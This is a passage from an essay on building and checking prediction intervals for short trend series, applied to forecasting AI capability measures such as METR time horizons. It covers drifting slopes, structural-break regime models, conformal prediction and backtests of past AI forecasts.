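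A quarterly series of chip sales that starts in 2023 has 16 values by the end of 2026. Using a bandwidth of 8 and one earlier value leaves seven residuals. The forecaster should model the chips sold each quarter, not the total to date. Each total includes all earlier sales, so neighbouring totals are strongly correlated even if sales are independent from one quarter to the next.

A time-varying autoregressive model is more promising for daily data, such as the rental price of a chip or the number of requests to an AI service. Three years of daily values give more than 1,000 points, and a company needs to forecast only a few steps ahead to plan next week's capacity. Deviations may also last several days. The FTSE series, on which the time-varying model did well, had similar conditions.

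### A local line without the autoregression

A forecaster could accept all these objections and still use a local straight line, which requires estimating only a height, a slope and the size of the scatter. If the scatter is normal and independent, the t-distribution gives a valid interval even with six points, without needing enough residuals to show how large rare shocks are. Epoch AI started its validation once each curve had at least four or five points. Das and Politis also allow forecasts from the trend alone as a quick way to compare bandwidths, although they call this suboptimal.

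This is the better default for capability series. It can follow a change of slope, which accounted for most of the gain in the invented series, and it works with irregular release dates, but it can't predict a later break.

But any dependence in the data remains when the model leaves out the autoregression. Suppose neighbouring quarterly deviations have a correlation of 0.5. A line fitted to six points will follow some of these deviations, so the residuals understate the scatter by about 25%. The variance of the slope is also 38% larger than the usual formula implies. A nominal 90% interval for one year ahead would then contain only about three-quarters of outcomes, and it would need to be about 1.5 times as wide to contain 90%.

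Six points are too few to estimate that correlation, since the standard error would be 0.35. The forecaster can instead calculate the interval for several plausible correlations. In the invented series, the six-point interval for quarter 16 runs from 11 to 47 hours if the deviations are independent, and from about 7 to 68 hours if the correlation is 0.5.

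## Allowing for a break after the last data point

Neither a single line nor a local fit allows for a change of slope between the last data point and the target date. If the old pace returned, the underlying trend in the invented series would be at 7.4 hours in quarter 16, below the 90% interval of 11 to 47 hours from the last six points. The tests that Casini and Perron survey can't help with such a change, because they detect breaks only in data that the forecaster already has.

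To cover a future change of pace, the forecaster has to assume how often the slope changes and how large the changes are.

A break that has started but not finished is easier to handle. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (Katz, 2026) models such a break in Airbnb data from the COVID-19 pandemic. The model follows an S-shaped curve from the old pattern to a new one, so it can forecast the rest of the shift. Its 80% intervals contained 79.6% of outcomes, compared with 66.1% for a simpler model that gave each period its own fixed adjustment. In a second data set, where the shift did not go steadily in one direction, the simpler model's coverage was slightly closer to 80%. Katz knew when the break began, and the model does not allow for another one.

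### A slope that drifts

The local linear trend model lets the slope follow a random walk:

value = level + measurement noise

level = previous level + slope + level shock

slope = previous slope + slope shock.

This is a state-space model, like the one that corrected for measurement errors of known size. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* describes a closely related family and points out that two models with the same central forecast can have different prediction intervals, depending on how the errors enter the model.

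A slope shock affects every later value. If the slope rises by 0.1 in the next quarter and stays there, the level is 0.1 higher after one quarter and 0.4 higher after four. For a forecast h quarters ahead, next quarter's slope shock therefore counts h times, the one after that h − 1 times, and the last one once. If each shock has variance q, together they add

q × (1² + 2² + … + h²) = q × h × (h + 1) × (2h + 1) ÷ 6

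to the forecast variance. The multiplier of q is 30 after one year, 204 after two and 650 after three. At long lead times it is close to h³/3, so doubling the lead time makes this part of the variance about eight times as large. Measurement noise adds the same amount at every lead time, level shocks add an amount proportional to h, and an error in a constant slope adds one proportional to h².

Suppose the slope shocks in the invented series have a standard deviation of 0.1 doublings a quarter, and there are no level shocks. One year ahead, these slope shocks add 30 × 0.01 = 0.30 to the variance of 0.25 from the six-point fit. With the same t multiplier as before (2.132), the interval runs from 8.8 to 12.0, or from 7.5 to 67 hours. This calculation is a simplification, because the full model would also re-estimate the current level and slope from all twelve points.

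Twelve points are far too few to estimate q. One way to estimate it is to subtract each quarter's change from the next quarter's change and average the squares of these differences. In the invented series, that average is 0.32. Measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.22 would account for 6 × 0.22² = 0.29, leaving 0.03 for the slope shocks. But chance could easily move the average by 0.2 in either direction, twenty times the value of 0.01 assumed for q.

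A drifting slope also describes the invented series badly. Its slope rose by 0.4 in one quarter, which is four standard deviations if the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1. Normally distributed shocks at least that large would occur about once in 16,000 quarters. A model with rare, large breaks is more realistic for a series that keeps one pace for a long time and then changes abruptly.

### Learning from past regimes

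Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) built such a model in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*. It divides the history into regimes, the stretches between breaks. In every period, the series either stays in its regime or moves to a new one.

Each regime has its own parameters, which the model treats as draws from a common distribution. It estimates the mean and spread of that distribution from the past regimes. If those regimes were similar, the spread is small and the next regime will probably resemble them, but if they differed a lot, the next one could have a much wider range of parameters. Data from before the last break therefore remain useful, even though the current regime has different parameters.

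The length of past regimes provides information about the chance of a new break. In the simplest version, the chance that a regime survives another period has a beta distribution, a common choice for an unknown probability. It has two settings, a and b, that describe what the forecaster believes beforehand. If the current regime has lasted n periods, the estimated chance of a break in the next one is

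(b + 1) ÷ (a + b + n + 1).

The forecaster uses the model to simulate many futures, randomly drawing whether and when breaks occur in each. A simulation keeps the current regime's parameters until a break, then draws new ones from the common distribution. The prediction interval is the range containing the middle 90% of the simulated values.

In the working-paper version, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) applied the model to the interest rate on three-month US government debt. They fitted it to monthly data from July 1947 to December 1997 and forecast each of the next 60 months. Within a regime, each month's rate depended on the previous month's. The data supported six breaks, and the regimes lasted between 3 and 13 years. The variance of the random errors was more than 150 times as large in the most volatile regime as in the least volatile one.

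The table compares this forecast with one from the same model that assumes no new breaks.

| | No new breaks | New breaks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes outside the 90% interval, 1998–2002 | 35% | 18% |
| Outcomes outside the 90% interval, 2001–2002 | 67% | 0% |
| Typical error of the central forecast, in percentage points | 1.58 | 1.37 |

Interest rates fell sharply after 2000, and a separate analysis of those five years suggested a break around that time. The interval that allowed for breaks was wide enough to contain the fall. Before 2001, however, going by the percentages, 11 of the first 36 outcomes fell outside it, compared with 5 for the interval without new breaks. Allowing for breaks changes the centre and shape of the forecast as well as its width, so it can reduce coverage while the old regime lasts.

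Other methods had larger typical errors, at 2.06 points for a model fitted to the full history and 2.00 for one fitted to a five-year window. Most of the improvement over these methods therefore came from fitting the latest regime well, and less than a third came from allowing for future breaks. The evidence is thin because all 60 forecasts start from December 1997 and follow a single path of interest rates. One fall in rates accounts for most of the difference between the two columns.

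Pesaran and colleagues suggest that the method worked because it pulls the parameters after a break towards the average of past regimes. They estimated that average from seven regimes, while the invented series has only two. Even with seven, they had to choose one prior setting carefully, because low values made the regimes look too similar.

### An allowance for the invented series

We can still do a simple version of this calculation by hand. The invented series had one break in twelve quarters, so suppose each future quarter has a one-in-twelve chance of a break. The two past slopes were 0.4 and 0.8, which have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.28. Suppose the slope after a break comes from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

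An earlier break affects more of the forecast. A break in quarter 13 replaces the current slope of 0.8 for all four quarters of the forecast, while a break in quarter 16 replaces it for only one.

| First break in quarter | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8.3% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Quarters at the new slope | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On average, the new slope is 0.2 below the current one. Multiplying each probability by the number of quarters and adding the results gives 0.77. The centre of the forecast therefore falls by 0.2 × 0.77 ≈ 0.15, from 10.4 to 10.25.

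The variance depends on the average squared difference between the new slope and the current one, which is 0.2² + 0.28² = 0.12. Multiplying each probability by the square of the number of quarters and adding the results gives 2.37. The average squared shift is therefore 0.12 × 2.37 = 0.28, and subtracting the square of the average shift leaves a variance of 0.26. This raises the total forecast variance from 0.25 to 0.51.

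The rough 90% interval is now 8.7 to 11.8, or 7 to 58 hours. It contains both 10.4, where the trend would be at the recent pace, and 8.8, where it would be at the old one. But 8.8 is so close to the lower limit that if the old pace returned immediately, about one in three outcomes would still fall below the interval.

This calculation ignores the 4% chance of a second break within the year. Including it would lower the added variance slightly, to 0.24, because a second break usually cuts short the effect of the first.

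Exact limits require a simulation. The rough interval is symmetric, but the forecast is lopsided because it mixes a narrow distribution, for the 71% chance of no break, with several wider ones that have lower centres. With at most one break, a simulation would leave the lower limit almost unchanged but reduce the upper limit to about 11.5, or 48 hours.

The next table repeats the rough calculation with other assumptions.

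| Chance of a break per quarter | New slope | Centre | 90% interval | In hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.4 | 9.3 to 11.5 | 11 to 47 |
| 1 in 24 | Mean 0.6, SD 0.28 | 10.3 | 9.0 to 11.7 | 8 to 54 |
| 1 in 12 | Mean 0.6, SD 0.28 | 10.25 | 8.7 to 11.8 | 7 to 58 |
| 1 in 6 | Mean 0.6, SD 0.28 | 10.1 | 8.3 to 11.9 | 5 to 64 |
| 1 in 12 | Half or double the current pace | 10.55 | 8.2 to 12.9 | 5 to 124 |

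Making breaks four times as frequent raises the upper limit only from 54 to 64 hours. The assumed size of the breaks matters more. With a mean slope of 0.6, about three in four breaks slow the trend down, because the current slope is above that mean. If a break is equally likely to halve or double the pace, the upper limit rises to 124 hours. An interval that allows for breaks can therefore still be too low if the forecaster assumes that an unusually fast pace will return to normal.

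At longer lead times, breaks and a drifting slope affect the interval differently. This table gives the half-width of the 90% interval in doublings. It uses the one-in-twelve chance of a break, with repeated breaks included, and slope shocks with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Lead time | Six-point fit alone | With breaks | With a drifting slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
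| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 years | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

A drifting slope can move arbitrarily far from its present value, but the slope after a break always comes from the same distribution. The variance added by breaks therefore cannot keep growing with the cube of the lead time, as it does with drift, and grows at most with the square. Even so, three years ahead, the upper limit of the interval with breaks is about 500 times the lower limit. One quarter ahead, allowing for either drift or breaks barely widens the interval.

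### How little one break reveals

The data barely support the estimate of a one-in-twelve chance, because it comes from a single break in twelve quarters. If breaks are independent and equally likely in every quarter, the 90% confidence interval for the quarterly chance runs from 0.4% to 34%, which means anything from one break in almost 60 years to one every three quarters.

The size of future breaks is even less certain. With only two past slopes, the 90% confidence interval for the standard deviation of slopes runs from 0.14 to 4.5 doublings a quarter. The upper end is implausible for AI, but we have to rely on general knowledge rather than the twelve values to dismiss it.

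Standard settings don't solve the problem, because they largely determine the answer when a regime is short. Pesaran and colleagues set both a and b to 0.5 when they dated past breaks, a choice meant to express no particular belief. After 99 months in a regime, by which point the data outweigh the settings, this implies a 1.5% chance of a break in the next month. After six quarters, it implies a 19% chance of a break in the next quarter, more than twice the one-in-twelve chance used above.

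The width of the interval therefore depends on judgement. A forecaster should publish the assumed break rate and slopes with the interval, so that readers who disagree can recalculate it. The main evidence that can inform those assumptions comes from the histories of other technologies, other AI benchmarks, and models of what causes progress to speed up or slow down.

### Breaks in other technologies

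Other technologies have much longer histories than AI benchmarks. If analysts found 100 independent breaks in 50 technologies observed for 20 years each, they could estimate the average rate of breaks to within about 16%. These histories would also include slowdowns, which are easy to underrate after several years of accelerating AI progress.

Farmer and Lafond did not test their 53 technologies for breaks, so their results don't provide a break rate. With any breaks left in the data, the squared forecast errors were about twice as large as a simple random walk predicted. The one-in-twelve allowance also doubles the variance in the invented series, which suggests it is not absurdly large. The comparison is loose, however, because a random walk already includes permanent shocks and the six-point fit does not.

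It is harder to convert a break rate from a slow technology to a fast one. Suppose the price of solar modules, which fell by about 10% a year for 33 years, had changed pace once in that time. That would be one break in 33 years, but also one in about five halvings of the price. At its old pace, METR's time horizon took three years to double five times. The same solar history could therefore justify a break rate for the time horizon of 3% a year or about 33% a year, depending on whether breaks scale with elapsed time or with the amount of progress.

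Breaks in a trend may arrive at a steady rate per calendar year, or more often when the field moves faster. Wars, recessions and changes in regulation mostly don't depend on the field's pace. But if breaks happen when one method stops producing gains and another replaces it, they should come sooner in a field that works through its methods faster. Historical break rates from other technologies are most useful as a check against assuming that breaks never happen.

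### Several benchmarks together

AI benchmarks avoid this conversion problem because they measure the pace of AI progress directly. Pooling them also reduces the risk of mistaking one benchmark's measurement error for a break. Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others is a better basis for estimating the size of a break than two slopes from a single noisy series.

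Pooling helps much less in estimating how often breaks happen. Suppose three benchmarks each cover 15 quarters and each has one break. If the breaks were independent, the 90% confidence interval for the chance of a break in any given quarter would run from 2% to 16%. If all three reflect the same event, there is only one break in 15 quarters, and the interval runs from 0.3% to 28%.

The AI evidence is closer to a single event. The three measures that sped up all did so around the time developers began releasing reasoning models. Epoch AI adds that, within the same few months, developers also increased their use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and of computing power for running models. These changes are so closely linked that they are hard to count as separate causes, let alone separate breaks.

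The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In the invented series, a ratio of 1.4 would raise the slope from 0.8 to 1.1, and a ratio of 1.9 would raise it to 1.5. Someone forecasting the best model from any company should give more weight to the lower figure.

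Analysts who choose benchmarks because progress on them accelerated will also overestimate how often breaks occur and how large they are. A fair count has to include WeirdML V2, on which Epoch AI found no acceleration.

### Causal models of compute and research automation

Past breaks cannot show what happens when a new cause appears. A causal model starts from the inputs to AI progress, such as computing power and research labour, and calculates how the pace should change as those inputs change. Pesaran and colleagues mention a similar extension of their method, in which the chance of a break depends on other variables instead of staying constant.

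Cotra's example starts from the estimate that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Progress in AI capability comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. They have to improve three times as fast if they used to account for half of all progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two-thirds.

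Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that experiment compute has not sped up. Progress then rises with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

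By this argument, a faster pace is hard to sustain without ever more help from AI, because the human workforce grows at about the old rate. But each better model may provide that help. If it does, the slope will keep rising, and it would be wrong to assume a constant chance of a break after which the slope returns, on average, to 0.6. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

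Other causal arguments predict a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, expected the pace to fall again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Raising that share from 1% to 50% multiplies reinforcement learning compute by 50, but after that it can grow only about as fast as total compute. METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before shows no such slowdown at that company. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers the possibility that Mythos was a temporary jump. If Anthropic trained it with an unusually large amount of compute, later models might improve more slowly as compute returned to its trend. But the post's rough estimate puts Mythos's training compute close to the longer trend, which weakens this argument.

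The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, turns such arguments into probabilities. It simulates many paths of AI progress in which the pace changes as AI takes over more research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They keep only the simulated paths that match this figure in November 2026. In the median remaining path, AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in February 2027. When they also require a speed-up factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later, because the paths that meet both conditions accelerate less steeply.

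A model like this can provide the direction of a break, its likely timing and the chance that one acceleration leads to another, which a short series cannot. A forecaster could convert the pace in each simulated path into a slope for the time horizon and use these slopes instead of the normal distribution with a mean of 0.6.

This approach is weak because its results depend mostly on assumptions about research. Cotra's estimate of the labour needed would change if experiments mattered much more than labour, and nobody has measured that balance precisely. Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, the speed-up that its developers now infer had less than a 4% chance, so the filtered forecast relies on a small and possibly unrepresentative set of paths. The speed-up is also uncertain. METR writes that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations,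 and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

These assumptions can affect an interval more than any choice of window. If the pace in the invented series doubled right after quarter 12, the trend would reach 13.6 in quarter 16, or 207 hours, which is above every interval in the tables for that quarter. A forecaster who gives this scenario a 1% chance can leave it outside a 90% interval. If the chance is 10%, the interval must include about half of the scenario's outcomes, so its upper limit must be around 207 hours. The forecaster has to judge whether the chance is nearer to 1% or 10%, because twelve quarterly values are not enough to determine it.

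## Checking whether the intervals cover

Twelve values can't show which assumption about future breaks is right, but a forecaster can apply the same method at past dates and count how often its intervals contained the outcome.

### A moving cut-off

To run such a backtest, the forecaster chooses a cut-off date, computes an interval from the data before it, and compares the interval with a later value. They then move the cut-off forward by one period and repeat. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts and Epoch AI's comparison of curves both worked this way. Every choice, including the choice of method, has to be made using only data from before the cut-off. A forecaster who picks the window length after looking at the whole series has used the same values that the intervals are supposed to predict.

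Revised data can also leak later information into a backtest. For example, a backtest with a cut-off in autumn 2025 should use the original estimate for GPT-5, because METR didn't publish the revised estimate, which is 55% higher, until January 2026. METR keeps both the original and revised estimates on its website and lists the date it added each model, so a forecaster can work out which figures were public at most cut-offs.

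Counting hits isn't enough to compare methods. A forecaster could achieve exactly 90% coverage by issuing nine infinitely wide intervals and then one of zero width. The interval score combines width and misses in one number, and lower is better:

score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside.

α is the intended share of misses, so for a 90% interval the distance counts 20 times. If the outcome falls inside, the score is just the width. The factor of 20 makes honest limits the best strategy. Raising the upper limit by 0.01 adds 0.01 to every score and saves 0.2 each time the outcome lies above the limit. The cost and the saving balance when 5% of outcomes lie above it.

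We can place the cut-off in the invented series after each quarter from 6 to 11 and compute a 90% interval for the next quarter. The widths and scores are in doublings.

| Method | Outcomes inside | Average width | Average penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line through all earlier quarters | 5 of 6 | 1.75 | 1.04 | 2.79 |
| Line through the last four quarters | 5 of 6 | 2.06 | 0.41 | 2.47 |
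| Random walk with drift | 5 of 6 | 1.67 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

All three methods have the same coverage, and the single line has the worst interval score. However, each method's penalty comes from a single miss. The four-point line missed in quarter 12, when its interval was only 0.65 doublings wide because the previous four values happened to lie almost exactly on a line. One slightly different value could have changed the ranking.

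The forecaster should also check whether outcomes fall above or below the centre of the interval. For the single line, all six were above it. If errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, all six would fall on the same side in only one of 32 backtests. The single line's forecasts were therefore consistently too low, even though five of the six outcomes fell inside their intervals.

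### Forecasts that overlap

The single line does much worse when forecasting one year ahead. With cut-offs after quarters 6, 7 and 8, the upper limits of its 90% intervals were 5.1, 5.3 and 6.7. The actual values a year later were 5.7, 6.6 and 6.9, all above those limits.

The three misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because all three forecast periods include quarters 9 and 10 and the same change of slope caused every miss. A well-calibrated method would miss three times in a row only once in 1,000 attempts if the forecasts were independent, but these are not.

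Yearly forecasts issued every quarter overlap. Two neighbouring forecasts share three of their four quarterly shocks, so if the shocks are permanent, their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The average error of ten such forecasts is then about as uncertain as the average of three independent errors. Issuing the same forecasts every week would lengthen the list of hits and misses but add hardly any information.

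One solution is to count each series only once. *Foundation or Formula?* includes a backtest on 1,000 monthly series, with 18-month forecasts from up to three cut-offs a year apart. Successive forecast periods overlapped by six months, so the researchers averaged the errors within each series before testing for differences between methods. Forecasters of AI progress can't do the same with a handful of benchmarks, especially when the same models set the records on all of them.

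### What ten forecasts can show

Suppose a method's 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes. In ten independent forecasts, the intervals have a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of containing all ten outcomes and a 12% chance (10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3) of containing exactly nine, so the method looks well calibrated 15% of the time. With true coverage of 80%, that rises to 38%.

Chance can also make a good method look bad. A method with a true coverage of 90% has a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer hits in ten forecasts. After nine hits in ten, the 90% confidence interval for the true coverage still runs from 61% to 99%. The backtest with six forecasts is even weaker evidence, because a method with a true coverage of 70% would get at least five hits 42% of the time.

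Thirty independent forecasts would be much more informative. A method with 70% coverage would then have less than a 1% chance of getting 27 or more hits. But thirty one-year forecasts that don't overlap take thirty years. Backtests of AI trends can expose gross errors, such as a line that is always too low, but they can't confirm that a 90% interval has 90% coverage.

### Setting the width from past errors

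Conformal prediction uses past forecast errors to set the width of the interval. It doesn't assume that the errors are normally distributed or that the forecasting model is correct. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the forecaster fits the model to one part of the data and measures its errors on another. With a time series, the forecaster can use the errors from a backtest.

The forecaster sorts the n past errors by absolute size. For a 90% interval, the half-width is the error with rank 0.9 × (n + 1), counting from the smallest and rounding up. The method requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The next error is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the chosen one.

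For a 90% interval with nine past errors, the rank is 9, so the largest error becomes the half-width. The next error has a one-in-ten chance of being larger. With eight errors, the formula gives 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth error, so the interval would have to be infinitely wide. A finite 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 past errors, and a 95% interval needs at least 19. Setting the upper and lower limits separately, with a 5% chance of a miss on each side, requires 19 errors even for a 90% interval. This requirement matters for METR's recent estimates because their errors are lopsided.

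These limits are tight in the invented series. For forecasts one quarter ahead, lines through the last four points give only eight errors, one too few. Lines through the last three points give nine, the largest of which is 0.63 doublings, so the 90% interval for quarter 13 is 7.6 ± 0.63, or 2.1 to 5.0 hours. For forecasts one year ahead, the three-point lines give only six errors, and the periods they cover overlap.

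Even when the errors are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average over the sets of past errors that the forecaster might have seen. With nine errors, there is a 13% chance that the largest is so small that the interval's true coverage is below 80%.

A change of pace violates exchangeability. The largest error in the invented series came in quarter 8, shortly after the slope rose. If the slope changed again in quarter 13, the next errors would probably be large too, and a forecaster could not predict this by ranking errors from steadier quarters.

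### Conformal prediction when the series drifts

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data whose distribution changes. The forecaster widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. For 90% intervals, the update is

new α = old α + γ × (0.1 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside and 0 if it didn't. The next interval then aims for a coverage of 1 − α. The constant γ determines how quickly α responds.

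The guarantee holds for any series, including one that breaks repeatedly. If α starts at 0.1, then after T forecasts the share of misses is within

(0.9 + γ) ÷ (γ × T)

of 10%. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their examples, for which the bound is 181 ÷ T. With 40 quarterly forecasts, that is more than 4, so the bound allows any share of misses from 0% to 100%. A γ of 0.1 gives a bound of 10 ÷ T, or 25 percentage points after ten years of quarterly forecasts. Narrowing that to five points would take 50 years.

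A larger γ also makes the intervals erratic. Suppose the forecaster starts with nine past errors and an α of 0.1, and the first interval misses. With γ = 0.1, α falls to 0.01, which requires a 99% interval, and a finite one needs at least 99 past errors. Each hit then raises α by 0.01 and adds one more past error, but the next six intervals are still infinitely wide. They count as hits, so the long-run coverage is correct even though these intervals are useless as forecasts.

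Long lead times delay the correction. A forecaster who issues one-year intervals every quarter has issued four of them before learning whether the first contained the outcome. If the slope changed during that year, all four may miss before α changes.

In 2023, Rina Foygel Barber, Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani took another approach, a weighted conformal prediction that gives older errors less weight, using weights the forecaster fixes in advance. For each past error, they consider how much, on a scale from 0 to 1, the joint distribution of the errors would change if that error swapped places with the new one. Coverage is at least 90% minus the weighted average of these changes. If the errors drift slowly and recent ones get most of the weight, coverage can fall only slightly below 90%.

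This guarantee applies to each forecast, not just to a long-run average, so it is better suited to short series. But the forecaster doesn't know how much the distribution has changed, and down-weighting past errors reduces the effective sample size. If the new error has a weight of 1, the past errors' weights must add up to at least 9 to give a finite 90% interval. When weights shrink by a factor of 0.95 per quarter, that takes 13 errors. With a factor of 0.8, the weights never add up to more than 4, so no amount of data would give a finite interval.

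The guarantee is very weak soon after a break. Suppose a forecaster has 13 errors, uses a factor of 0.95, and knows that the trend broke before the last six. The seven older errors hold 41% of the total weight. If those seven could differ from the new error in any way, the guaranteed coverage is 90% − 41% = 49%. Actual coverage may be much higher, but proving that requires an assumption about the size of the break.

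With data on a few dozen AI models, split conformal prediction is still a useful check on an interval from a formula. If the formula gives a half-width of 0.4 doublings and two of the last nine errors were larger than 0.6, the interval is probably too narrow.

### Learning the width from other series

A forecaster with a short series can also use a model already trained on many other series. *SynForecast* tests this with a small neural network. When only a few dozen observations were available, training the network on artificial series first lowered its errors by up to 34% compared with training from scratch. But a classical baseline had the lowest error in nine of the ten combinations of data frequency and history length.

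Those results concern the central forecast, but *Foundation or Formula?* also measures coverage. It tests TimesFM-3, which Google Research released on 31 August 2026 after training it on more than a trillion data points. The researchers fixed their main design on 8 September, before forecasting anything. They generated series from nine known processes at four lengths, from 24 to 200 observations, with 200 series for each combination. They forecast the next 12 values of all 7,200 series with TimesFM-3 and five classical methods. Because the series were new, TimesFM-3 could not have seen them in training.

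Averaged over the nine processes, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained between 80% and 83% of outcomes at every length. The classical intervals contained too few at 24 observations. But in these averages, intervals that are too wide offset others that are too narrow. For single combinations of process and length, TimesFM-3's coverage ranged from 58% to 92%. It was typically 4.7 percentage points away from 80%, compared with 6.6 for an automatic ARIMA model, a classical method that combines autoregression with differences between values, and 10.1 for automatic exponential smoothing. None of the methods gave reliable intervals on all nine processes.

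In the process with a structural break, the level jumps 70% of the way through the series by ten times the standard deviation of the noise. In a series of 24 points, the jump makes the typical change from one value to the next about 1.8 times as large. The classical methods treat the jump as an ordinary shock that could happen again at any time, so their 80% intervals contained nearly every outcome. TimesFM-3's narrower intervals had the best interval score at every series length.

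Whether intervals become too wide after an AI trend changes depends on the type of change. After a jump, the simulated series stays near its new level, so a forecast that starts from the latest values has roughly the right centre and an unnecessarily wide range. But if the slope changes, a forecast based on the old pace falls further behind every quarter. In the invented series, the single line's estimated scatter also grew after the break, but its one-year intervals missed all three times.

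None of the nine processes has a trend that suddenly steepens. The closest is an S-shaped curve that levels off. In a follow-up test with forecasts of 48 steps and series of 200 observations, this curve had flattened near a value of 200 when the forecast began, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last step. Coverage also declined at longer lead times, from 79% of outcomes over the first 12 steps to 76% over the last 24 for TimesFM-3's 80% intervals, and from 76% to 72% for automatic ARIMA's.

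Results on real data were mixed. On the 1,000 monthly series, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 77% of outcomes, compared with 80% for a combination of three classical methods. On 101 American economic series, TimesFM-3 was about as accurate as the classical methods, but its forecasts continued a few recent movements for far too long, including the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. It might make the same error after a brief acceleration in an AI trend. TimesFM-3 also doesn't output percentiles below the 10th or above the 90th, so a 90% interval requires an added assumption about the tails.

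### How AI trend forecasts have turned out

The public record of AI forecasts is too small to measure coverage, and many forecasts come without a range. We can still compare individual forecasts with what happened.

Progress in 2025 fell short of two fast forecasts. ryan_greenblatt had seen "reasonably compelling arguments" for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August. ryan_greenblatt noted that month that this had not happened. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of 8 hours. With METR's January 2026 tasks, the gap is 1.2 doublings, so the choice of tasks accounts for a third of the original miss.

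The second was *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, was 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the scenario's accelerating curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, which would have required a nearly tenfold increase in less than five months. Another pointed out that in the scenario, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench rose from about 64% to 85% by the end of August. Days before that deadline, the actual best score had reached 75%, about half of the predicted rise.

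Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the best time horizon at the end of the year is easier to score because it included a range. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40. That is a 60% interval, so a well-calibrated forecaster should expect four in ten such ranges to miss. In March, after METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

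Faisal reports a work-week horizon from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. That is roughly 40 hours, the upper limit of Cotra's January range. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and METR measures a suitable model at the end of December, it would find a horizon of about 52 hours, just outside the range. The interval score (on a base-2 log scale) is 1.4 at 40 hours and would be 8.0 at 100 hours. So far, the range looks much better than Cotra expected in March.

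Measurement error makes the verdict less certain. METR's old tasks were unreliable above 16 hours, so they could not have been used to score most of Cotra's range. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capability, although the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. The November tasks cover longer horizons, but they are different tasks. METR also found in March that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 35%. A 35% reduction would lower the November figure from 40 hours to 26, close to Cotra's median.

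Cotra's range was also narrow compared with the measurement error. If we treat it as an interval from a normal distribution on a log scale, its standard deviation is about 0.84 doublings. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a measurement error of about 0.93 doublings. A forecast of METR's next published figure would therefore have needed a wider range than Cotra's even if the trend had been certain.

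The AI Futures Project's August 2026 distribution gave less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred that speed-up from METR's report. The forecast was therefore too low, an error in the opposite direction to that of *AI 2027* in 2025. Lifland and colleagues now place the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

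A result with less than a 4% chance lies above the upper limit of a central 90% interval. One such surprise is strong evidence for any model that gave the result a higher probability, though it doesn't prove that a method is badly calibrated. The result would favour a model that gave it 20% over the AI Futures distribution by a factor of at least five.

However, the outcome is an estimate. The factor of 1.7 is AI's 80% share of a doubling, calculated on a log scale. If the total speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation would give only 1.2, and the August distribution presumably gave that a much higher probability. Outsiders can't narrow the estimate because of Anthropic's redactions to METR's report.

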